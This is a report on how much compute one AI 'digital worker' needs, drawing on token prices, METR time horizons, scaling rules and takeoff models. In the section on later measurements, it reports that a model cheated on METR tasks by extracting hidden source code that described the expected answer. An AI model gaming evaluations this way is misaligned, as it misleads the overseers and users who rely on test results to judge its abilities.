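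We can convert dollars into chips by assuming that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. That is reasonable, since a $30,000 chip written off over four years costs 86 cents an hour before electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. At $2, the lowest hourly costs of the agents in Ord's data equal the rent on between 0.2 and 20 H100s, and an engineer's $120 an hour equals the rent on 60.

This method overstates the compute, because token prices also cover research, staff and profit. Epoch AI puts the price of GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, so an hour-long software task costs $1 to $10, while an engineer would earn $50 to $100 for it. Ten dollars would rent an H100 for five hours, enough to nominally perform 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Writing a million tokens takes only 1 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the model's size, so the $10 would buy 30 to 180 times as much compute as the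 output needs. Some of the difference pays for chips that stand idle or wait for data, and some goes to the developer, but one can't tell from the price alone how much goes to each.

### Why tokens get cheaper while bills go up

The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. Those two factors often move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. The cost fell only to about a third, so the price per token must have nearly tripled even though the work became cheaper.

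The cost of running the best models has more often risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens that models used on benchmarks by the lowest market prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Token prices generally fell, but the cost of running the leading models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

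Among models that offered the best score for the money, the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because the data covered only 19 models. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

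Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the decline is due to better algorithms. They look only at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition keeps prices close to costs. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they find a threefold improvement a year. GATE takes the shortcut of applying training gains, a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year, to runtime compute, and the threefold estimate suggests that this is, if anything, slightly cautious. But the estimate is a residual, so it includes anything else that made open-weight models cheaper to serve.

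A broader set of prices fell more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a measure of capability based on 64 benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Developers hardly changed the prices of existing models. The decline came from more capable new models priced about the same as the old ones, and it stopped in the first seven months of 2026.

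The size of the decline depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the ten that Zhu uses to link older and newer models show signs that developers may have trained on the questions. Without those six, the decline is about 30% a year. An earlier version of the paper also reported a fall in the price per completed task, but Zhu has withdrawn that result because the data contained only one measurement of each model's token use, from summer 2026.

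A fall of 40% a year is much smaller than the 80 to 90% that Gundlach and colleagues found. One reason is that Zhu measures the price per token, so a model that solves the same problem with fewer tokens doesn't count as cheaper. The studies also cover different periods, and prices fell quickly early on. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Zhu also covers the whole market while the other studies follow the cheapest models, but this matters less, because even the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37 to 57% a year in Zhu's data.

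Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a completed task has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Lynette Bye gave the same rate in a September 2026 article for Epoch AI. Zhu can't test this rate because the per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models the estimate uses.

For a takeoff model, the practical question is how long AI remains too expensive to use on a task it can already do. Ord fears that the tasks agents can do economically will lag further and further behind those they can do in tests. Epoch AI replies that all the models in his comparison were among the best when they came out, so his data don't show how quickly the cost of matching an earlier level of performance falls. It estimates that this cost falls very roughly 5 to 10-fold a year, but cautions that small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work.

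Both can be right, and the rate of decline determines the delay. Suppose an agent starts at $350 an hour, the figure for o3 at its limit, and an engineer costs $120. If the agent's cost falls fivefold a year, it matches the engineer's after eight months. If it falls by 40% a year, as token prices did in Zhu's index, and the number of tokens stays the same, reaching the engineer's cost takes just over two years.

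### The estimates side by side

The table gives the number of H100s, at nominal speed, that one digital worker uses while working. GATE's figure is for chips that run continuously all year.

| Basis of the estimate | H100s per worker | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, hardest task | 33 | 0.003 to 330,000 |
| Brain, Davidson's AGI with 2020 algorithms | 10 | |
| Brain, Carlsmith | 1 | 0.01 to 100 |
| Hourly cost of agents at their cheapest, from Ord's figures | | 0.2 to 20 |
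| Tokens, from OpenAI's stock of chips | 0.2 | 0.005 to 4 |
| Tokens, simple count for 100 billion parameters | 0.007 | 0.0008 to 0.17 |

The highest estimate is nearly 5,000 times the lowest. GATE and Carlsmith both start from the brain but differ by a factor of 33, because the modellers make different allowances for inefficient software. The two token estimates differ by a factor of about 30, mostly because real chips run well below their nominal speed and Epoch AI assumes more tokens for a day's work. The estimate from costs is higher still, since buyers pay for more than chips.

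The remaining gap between the estimates is largely due to the work they cover. The estimates from tokens and costs apply to tasks that AI can do now, and nearly all the measurements are of programming. The brain estimates are for an AI that could do anything a person can. GATE's requirement varies by task, so it can be compared with the compute today's agents use. An agent with 100 billion active parameters that writes a million tokens a day for 250 days a year uses 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a year. In GATE, a task with this requirement is about halfway between the easiest and the hardest.

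When the simulation starts, however, AI can do only the easiest tenth of tasks, and none of them needs more than about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a year. By the simple count, a coding agent uses some 6,000 times as much. Programming may be one of the harder tasks, and AI learned it early. It seems at least as likely that the low end of GATE's scale is too low for general-purpose models, because Epoch AI based it on software that could only read printed characters. If so, there would be far fewer digital workers for the easier tasks than the trillions in GATE, though still plenty for the first tenth of tasks.

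Current agents provide less evidence about the longest tasks. GPT-5's hourly cost rose about ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks in Ord's data, so work that takes a person months could need far more compute per hour than anything METR has tested. The brain is still the only basis for estimating that requirement, and it is a poor one. But the compute needed for a given task also falls over time. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to run models to a third each year, the difference between GATE's 33 chips and Carlsmith's one amounts to about three years of progress, and the difference between 33 chips and the simple token count amounts to nearly eight years.

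## What counts as equivalent to a human worker

All of these figures treat a digital worker as interchangeable with a person. In *GATE*, the two are perfect substitutes within a task, and doubling the compute doubles the work done. Both assumptions are reasonable for translating a stack of unrelated letters, but harder to defend when the steps of a job must be done in order or when mistakes have serious consequences.

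### Working hours

A person works about 40 hours a week, while a chip can run for all 168. A system that matches a person hour for hour can therefore do the work of 4.2 people. A modeller can count it as one worker or as 4.2, but must use the same convention for the runtime requirement. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second comes to 3.2 × 10²² FLOP over a calendar year, but 7 × 10²¹ over 2,000 working hours. Davidson's 10 trillion copies of the first AGI, running nonstop, would work as many hours as 42 trillion people.

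The choice of what counts as equivalent to a human worker shifts dates without changing growth rates. In the earlier example of an economy with 100 human workers and enough chips to run one digital worker, digital workers outnumber people after about 21 years. If that first digital worker counts as 4.2 human workers, it takes about 14 years.

The full factor of 4.2 also requires useful work at all hours. A firm that buys enough chips to answer its customers at midday will have idle chips at night, unless it has other jobs that can wait until then.

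### Ten copies or one fast worker

The formula for N gives ten both for ten copies of a worker and for one worker who is ten times as fast, but the fast worker can finish a job sooner. Suppose a job takes one worker 40 hours, and half of it consists of steps that must follow one another. The fast worker finishes in four hours. Ten copies take 22 hours, because they can share only the other half. Even a million copies would need 20 hours for the sequential steps, a limit that computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

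METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar distinction. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so 1,000 copies of a model could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Even when people can work in parallel, they may duplicate each other's efforts, especially in research. Economists allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ between zero and one, so that N researchers achieve as much as N^λ would without any duplication. They often set λ at around 0.7. Ten copies then achieve as much as five, 100 as much as 25, and 1,000 as much as 126. It would take 27 copies to match one researcher working ten times as fast. These exponents were chosen with human researchers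 in mind. Copies of one model might do worse, because they tend to have the same ideas, or better, because they can share everything they find.

The formula can also undercount. METR finds that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps. An agent five times as fast as a person is worth more than five people on a job that those people can't split among themselves.

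METR has also compared what AI and human labour achieve as spending rises. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which uses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving the record. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved no gains that held up when checked. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal gains the "expenditure horizon". The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR's estimates of the horizon range from $0 to $3,300.

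If that pattern holds elsewhere, no fixed exchange rate between compute and workers can be right for both small and large budgets. But METR considers the human figure very uncertain, and the agents started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times.

### What retrying costs

An agent that fails a task can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier attempts, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. A 50% success rate therefore doubles the compute per finished task, and a 20% rate multiplies it by five, so the same chips supply half or a fifth as many digital workers.

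This rule assumes that someone can recognise a success with little effort. Programmers can often do this by running tests. A research plan, however, may look finished and still be wrong, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that people may need to substantially correct work that agents appear to have completed. If a person has to check every attempt, the cost includes that person's time as well as compute.

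The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, but they often aren't. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is near the limit of GPT-5's abilities. The model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If the agent tries each of 90 such tasks up to five times, with a 50% chance of success per attempt on the mixed ones, it solves about 59 tasks in about 238 attempts. That is about four attempts per solved task, whereas the rule predicts two. More retries would hardly reduce the number left unsolved.

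### The same model at two standards

METR summarises an agent's reliability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it is expected to complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

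The number of workers a model can replace depends on the success rate required. In a hypothetical company with 100 programmers, 20 work on 15-minute jobs, 50 on two-hour jobs and 30 on eight-hour jobs. Opus 4.5 would take over the work of 70 people if the company gave it every job on which it succeeds at least half the time, but the work of only 20 if the company required an 80% success rate.

The two horizons are points on one curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives the formula

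horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. The same curve then gives a horizon of about seven minutes at 90% success and about 20 seconds at 98%. In a note on the limitations of the method, METR (2026) says that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. It also warns that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks of each length, more than its whole set contains, so the 20 seconds is only an illustration.

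The gap between the horizons may also be exaggerated. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. METR altered the data for a later model, Opus 4.6, so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both extremes applied to Opus 4.5, the gap would shrink from a factor of 11 to about 3.5.

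### Later measurements

METR has since expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and corrected an error that had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. The larger set narrowed the range for Opus 4.5, but newer models have longer horizons and their ranges are wide again.

| Model and date of measurement | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
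| Opus 4.5, larger set, January 2026 (before the correction) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours, if cheating counts as failure |

One difficulty is that few people have been timed on the longest tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reports measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the rest. The best models also succeed at most of the hard tasks, so few tasks are left that could show the limits of their abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives these reasons for not taking the time horizon figure for Opus 4.6 literally. Cotra wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

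METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model tested on the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimates the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but considers none of these numbers robust. Cheating also undermines the rule for retrying, because the first attempt that seems to succeed may be a fake.

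METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The update also tests judgement. METR staff scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

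Success rates in ordinary work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the 16-minute figure upward to account for impossible tasks and faulty tools.

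Part of the difference comes from the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and mistakes have consequences in only a few. Part also comes from the people METR times, who are skilled professionals but new to the problem. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. If so, an agent that does the work of ten newcomers could be equivalent to only one expert.

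### Adding up workers across tasks

An AI system's abilities vary far more between tasks than most people's do. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, although the same researchers do all three as part of their jobs. Across a wider range of work, METR finds that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

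A total number of digital workers therefore requires weights. Wages are the obvious choice, but they change when AI does the work. In the earlier example of design and assembly, with an elasticity of one half, 100 people do each task and earn the same. AI then adds the work of 900 designers, which counts as 900 workers at the old wages. But with ten times as much design and no more assembly, an extra hour of design is worth only a hundredth of an extra hour of assembly. At the new wages, the 900 digital designers are worth nine assemblers.

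Both figures are correct. The first measures how many people it would take to do the same work, and the second measures how much the last unit of that work is worth. Output in the example rises by 82%, which a reader could not guess from either figure.

### Defining the worker task by task

The modellers can reply that they never need a total, because they define N for each task and enter the tasks separately in the production function. This deals with uneven ability, at least between tasks.

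Under this definition, the modeller can also include working hours and failed attempts in the runtime requirement. If an agent needs two attempts per finished task, R doubles and N halves. An economist whose review of GATE was published by Epoch AI still finds the word "worker" misleading, because people switch instances of a model on and off as needed. On this view, N is a rate of work, like horsepower, so there is no need to divide AI labour into individual workers.

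This definition of N leaves the modeller to decide how broad a task should be and what standard of quality AI must meet. "AI research" is too broad if agents succeed at 79% of one part and 25% of another. Dividing it further gives more uniform tasks, but each then needs its own runtime requirement, and someone has to connect the pieces. GATE treats a task as one that AI either can or can't do at a given level of compute, so the modeller must also choose a threshold before estimating R, such as METR's 50% or 80%, or the 98% that some buyers demand.

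Defining N by task doesn't solve the problem of speed either, because N measures the work done in a year, not how long each piece takes. That matters little for producing separate goods and services, which is all that digital workers do in GATE. It matters more when they do research, as in Davidson's model, which needs an exponent such as λ to allow for duplicated effort. If λ were 0.7, then 10 trillion copies working in parallel would achieve as much research as about 1.3 billion that never duplicated each other's work, though no one has observed such an exponent over a range that wide.

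## How the cost of running a model grows with its training

Under any definition of a digital worker, the compute it needs depends on the model that does the work. Developers improve models largely by using more compute to train them, and some of that compute goes into making the models bigger. Bigger models need more operations for every token. By a common rule of thumb, a model trained with a hundred times as much compute needs ten times as much compute to produce each token.

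### The square-root rule

N here means the number of parameters in a model, not the number of digital workers, and D means the number of tokens in its training data. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. A whole training run therefore uses

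C = 6ND.

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. They concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a set of exam-style tests, compared with Gopher's 60%, and cost about a quarter as much to run.

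Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so N = √(C/120) and

compute per token = 2N = 2√(C/120).

The rule gives 913 billion parameters and 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP per token for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and 9.1 trillion parameters and 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per token for one trained with 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, in February 2025.

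Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with training compute, and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With these exponents, a hundredfold increase in training compute raises runtime compute per token by a factor of 8 to 10. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the original parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those calculated with a standard formula, but the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

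The larger worked example uses 10²⁸ FLOP, about 17,000 times what Chinchilla used, so it extrapolates far beyond this evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets. If so, running the largest models would take less compute than the rule implies.

### Putting the training cluster to work

When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run the model. Training took 6ND operations and each token now takes 2N, so in the time that training took, the chips can process

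6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens,

or three times as many as the model was trained on. N cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on the model's size or on the ratio of 20.

For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, D is about 18 trillion tokens and 3D about 55 trillion. If training took 100 days, the chips could process about 6.3 million tokens a second. That would be enough for 550,000 digital workers if each needs a million tokens a day, as in the earlier example.

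| Training compute | Parameters | FLOP per token | Tokens per second after a 100-day run | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 630,000 | 55,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 913 billion | 1.8 × 10¹² | 6.3 million | 550,000 |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 63 million | 5.5 million |

The developer needs 100 times as many chips in each row as in the row above, but gets only ten times as many workers. The workers in the lower rows should be more capable, so counting workers understates what the larger cluster can do. The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient at running models as at training them, which is optimistic when a model writes long answers.

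### Smaller models, longer training

The ratio of 20 gives the best model for a given training budget, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) minimise the total compute for training and running in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. For example, a developer who plans a model with 13 billion parameters, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime, can get the same quality from a model with 7 billion parameters by training it on more data. The smaller model takes about 0.7 × 10²² more operations to train but 2.4 × 10²² fewer to run, which reduces total compute by 17%.

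Overtraining means training a model on more data than would make the best use of the training compute. To see how far it can go, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters. The smallest was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter training runs had predicted.

Overtraining reduces the compute needed to run a model, but it doesn't by itself change how fast that compute grows with training compute. Training a model with N parameters on r tokens per parameter takes C = 6rN² operations, and running it takes 2N, or 2√(C/6r), operations per token. Raising r from 20 to 200 cuts the compute per token by a factor of about 3.2 for the same training compute. If r then stays at 200, a hundredfold increase in training compute still multiplies the compute per token by ten. The compute per token grows more slowly than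 this only while developers keep raising r.

Meta increased the training data per parameter between two generations of its Llama models, an example used in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B both have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion. Training compute rose 7.5-fold, so by the square-root rule the compute needed to run the model should have risen 2.7-fold per token. It hardly changed, because the number of parameters and the arithmetic per parameter stayed the same.

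Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also separates the cost of running a model from the cost of training. A developer can pay to train a very large model and then serve customers with a much smaller one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, attributes most of the recent gains in running efficiency to distillation. According to Scientific American, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024, though distillation is only one possible reason for the drop.

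Developers also use compute to generate training text with models. If generating each training token takes as much compute as learning from it, the whole run takes 12ND operations instead of 6ND, with no increase in the model's size. The same amount of compute as the whole run could then later process 6D tokens instead of 3D.

### Sparse models and the limits of memory

A sparse model, or mixture of experts, divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of these groups for each token. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, according to Digital Applied (2026). These active parameters determine the amount of arithmetic in both training and running, so the 3D result still holds. But the chips must store all 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 H100s.

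Chips often take longer to read a model's parameters from memory than to do the arithmetic, unless they share each reading across a large enough batch of requests served at once. According to a formula in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), an H100 running a model with two-byte parameters needs a batch of about 300 before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With a batch of 30, each token takes about ten times as much chip time as the number of operations suggests.

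In a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, the time spent reading parameters from memory is proportional to N, as is the amount of arithmetic. Slow memory therefore makes tokens more expensive without changing the square-root growth in their cost. Erdil's estimates for well-run systems fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 405B has 5.8 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B and costs 4.9 times as much per token ($1.31 per million tokens, compared with $0.27).

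Sparse models save less on running costs than their active parameter counts suggest. If a model uses one expert in 33 for each token, a batch of ten requests needs about a quarter of the experts, but a batch of 100 needs 95% of them. The chips then read nearly the whole model at every step. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about a twentieth of its parameters for each token, but Erdil estimates that it costs $1.10 per million tokens, not much less than Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 does generate tokens almost twice as fast as Llama.

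Larger models are slower as well as more expensive to run. In Erdil's analysis, the shortest possible time per token in a dense model grows roughly with the square root of N, its number of parameters. Google's PaLM models needed 4 milliseconds per token with 8 billion parameters, 13 with 62 billion and 32 with 540 billion. If N grows with the square root of training compute, using 100 times the training compute makes a model about three times slower. The slowdown matters most for tasks whose steps must be done in sequence.

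### Long contexts

The figure of 2N also leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. With full attention, this work per token grows in proportion to the length of the context, the text the model is processing. In a model of Chinchilla's shape, attention would take as much arithmetic as everything else at about 53,000 tokens of context, and nearly 19 times as much at a million.

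Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input for the same output, they could generate only 500 million. Each output token then takes 40 times as much capacity, mostly because the model has to process 16 times as much input. If input tokens are counted too, the capacity used per token rises about 2.8-fold.

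Developers can reduce the compute needed to process long contexts by changing a model's design. In September 2026, Epoch AI published measurements of how long leading models took to start answering prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. According to the fitted curves, adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delays the start of an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.14 seconds when the prompt is 100,000 tokens long, and by 0.32 seconds when it is a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the delay is 0.13 seconds at either length. The results for Claude Opus 5 also fit a straight line but were too noisy to rule out a curve.

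The waiting time includes network delays and queues, so it is only indirect evidence of compute, but it matches how the companies charge. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI later found the same upward curve in GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.1 Sol had 59% less curvature than GPT-6 Sol. Training compute alone therefore can't predict what a long job will cost, even for models released within months of each other.

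### How large recent models are

Until 2023, the largest models grew quickly. Erdil puts GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. He estimates from prices and speeds that two later models were smaller than GPT-4, with about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though these estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. At the end of 2024, he gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4.

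Evidence on whether that happened is poor, because the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models. One researcher estimated sizes from how many obscure facts each model knows, and got 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. In a 2026 forum post, Benjamin and Lawrence corrected a scoring problem and removed ambiguous questions, which lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they trust neither number. Even a reliable estimate would be weak evidence of running costs, because knowledge of facts follows a model's total parameters much more closely than its active ones.

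Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reports a finding by the research firm Omdia that the parameter counts of the largest models have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021. By GATE's rule of thumb, the largest training runs grow about 3.2-fold a year, so under the square-root rule model sizes would have grown by nearly 80% a year. Omdia must have partly relied on guesses about closed models, but modest errors would not explain so large a gap.

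Epoch AI's guess that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters supports the same conclusion. Under the square-root rule, a model of that size would be trained with 3 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra had already used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Unless OpenAI trained GPT-5 with far less compute than Gemini Ultra, running GPT-5 takes much less compute than the rule implies.

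### The rule in takeoff models

GATE and the Full Takeoff Model base the runtime requirement of their most capable AI on the brain, so neither needs the square-root rule to set a starting value. The rule matters when a modeller changes the training requirement. Lowering Davidson's training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP left only 32,000 initial workers when the runtime requirement stayed the same. If the runtime requirement fell with the square root of the training requirement, there would be 320 million workers, or 3.2 million with an exponent of a quarter instead of a half. Davidson's worry that an easily trained AGI might have too few copies to speed up research therefore depends heavily on this exponent.

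In GATE, the runtime requirement rises much faster than it would under the square-root rule. Between the first new task that AI can take on and the hardest one, each hundredfold increase in the training requirement comes with a 550-fold increase in the minimum compute per worker. The rule would give a tenfold increase. To account for the remaining factor of 55, a digital worker would have to use about 55 times as many tokens in a year, or far more compute per token because of longer contexts. Agents do use more tokens per hour of human work on longer tasks, but no measurements cover a range nearly this wide.

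Modellers would also have to apply the rule to physical compute, but takeoff models usually measure training in effective compute. If effective training compute rises a hundredfold and better algorithms account for a factor of ten, physical compute rises only tenfold, and the model should grow only about 3.2-fold.

The square root is better used as a high estimate of how fast the cost per token grows than as a central one. A modeller could start from the measured cost of serving current models and try exponents between zero and a half, with tokens per task and context length as separate inputs. The exponent seems to be near the bottom of that range for recent models. It probably can't stay there forever, because small models gain less and less from extra training data, and Erdil expects larger models to make better use of large amounts of runtime compute.

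The choice of exponent matters a great deal over increases in training as large as those in takeoff models. If physical compute supplied all of Davidson's 10,000-fold increase in training during takeoff, each token would require 100 times as much compute by the end with an exponent of a half, and ten times as much with an exponent of a quarter.

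## Trading training compute against runtime compute

The square-root rule compares models of different capability. A model trained with more compute is more capable, but it also uses more compute for each token it generates. Developers can also hold capability fixed and trade training compute against runtime compute. They can train a large model that answers a question at the first attempt, or a smaller one that gets the same result by reasoning for longer or trying many answers. On a chart of training compute against runtime compute per task, the combinations that give the same result form a curve of equal capability.

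Runtime compute falls along this curve as training compute rises. This is consistent with the square-root rule because a larger model can use more compute per token but less per answer. Suppose a large model uses three times as much compute per token as a small one, but answers a hard question in 1,000 tokens while the small one needs 30,000. The large model then uses a tenth as much compute to answer the question.

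### The formula in GATE

*GATE* describes the curve with the formula

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m).

As before, C_T is the largest training run. The runtime multiplier, ι (iota), is the runtime compute spent on a task divided by the minimum a large enough model would need. The tradeoff slope, m, is how many factors of ten of runtime compute replace one factor of ten of training compute. The formula expresses capability as the size of the training run that would achieve the same result without extra runtime compute.

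For example, developers might train a model with 10³⁰ FLOP and run it with a multiplier of 100. If m is 2, the result is 10³⁰ × 100^(1/2) = 10³¹ FLOP. The model can then do what a model trained with ten times as much compute could do using the minimum runtime compute.

GATE allows m to range from 1 to 4. The higher it is, the worse runtime compute is as a substitute for training.

| Tradeoff slope m | 10³⁰ FLOP of training with a multiplier of 100 is equivalent to | Multiplier that replaces ten times the training |
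|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³² | 10 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 × 10³¹ | 16 |
| 2 | 10³¹ | 100 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 10,000 |

The planner in GATE uses extra runtime compute only on the tasks that need it. Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that someone can use 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep maths problem and the normal amount on everything else. Making a model bigger, by contrast, increases the compute needed for every task.

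### Evidence from a board game

The cleanest measurement comes from Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. He could vary runtime compute without retraining the networks because the size of the search can differ between training and play.

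During training, each search covered 64 positions. Jones then took networks from different stages of training on the largest board and tested them with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. He rated them by their results against each other, on a scale where zero was perfect play. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could reach the same rating with about 15 times less runtime compute, until the search was down to a single position. This implies an m of about 1.2.

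Jones was surprised that runtime compute could replace training so easily. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

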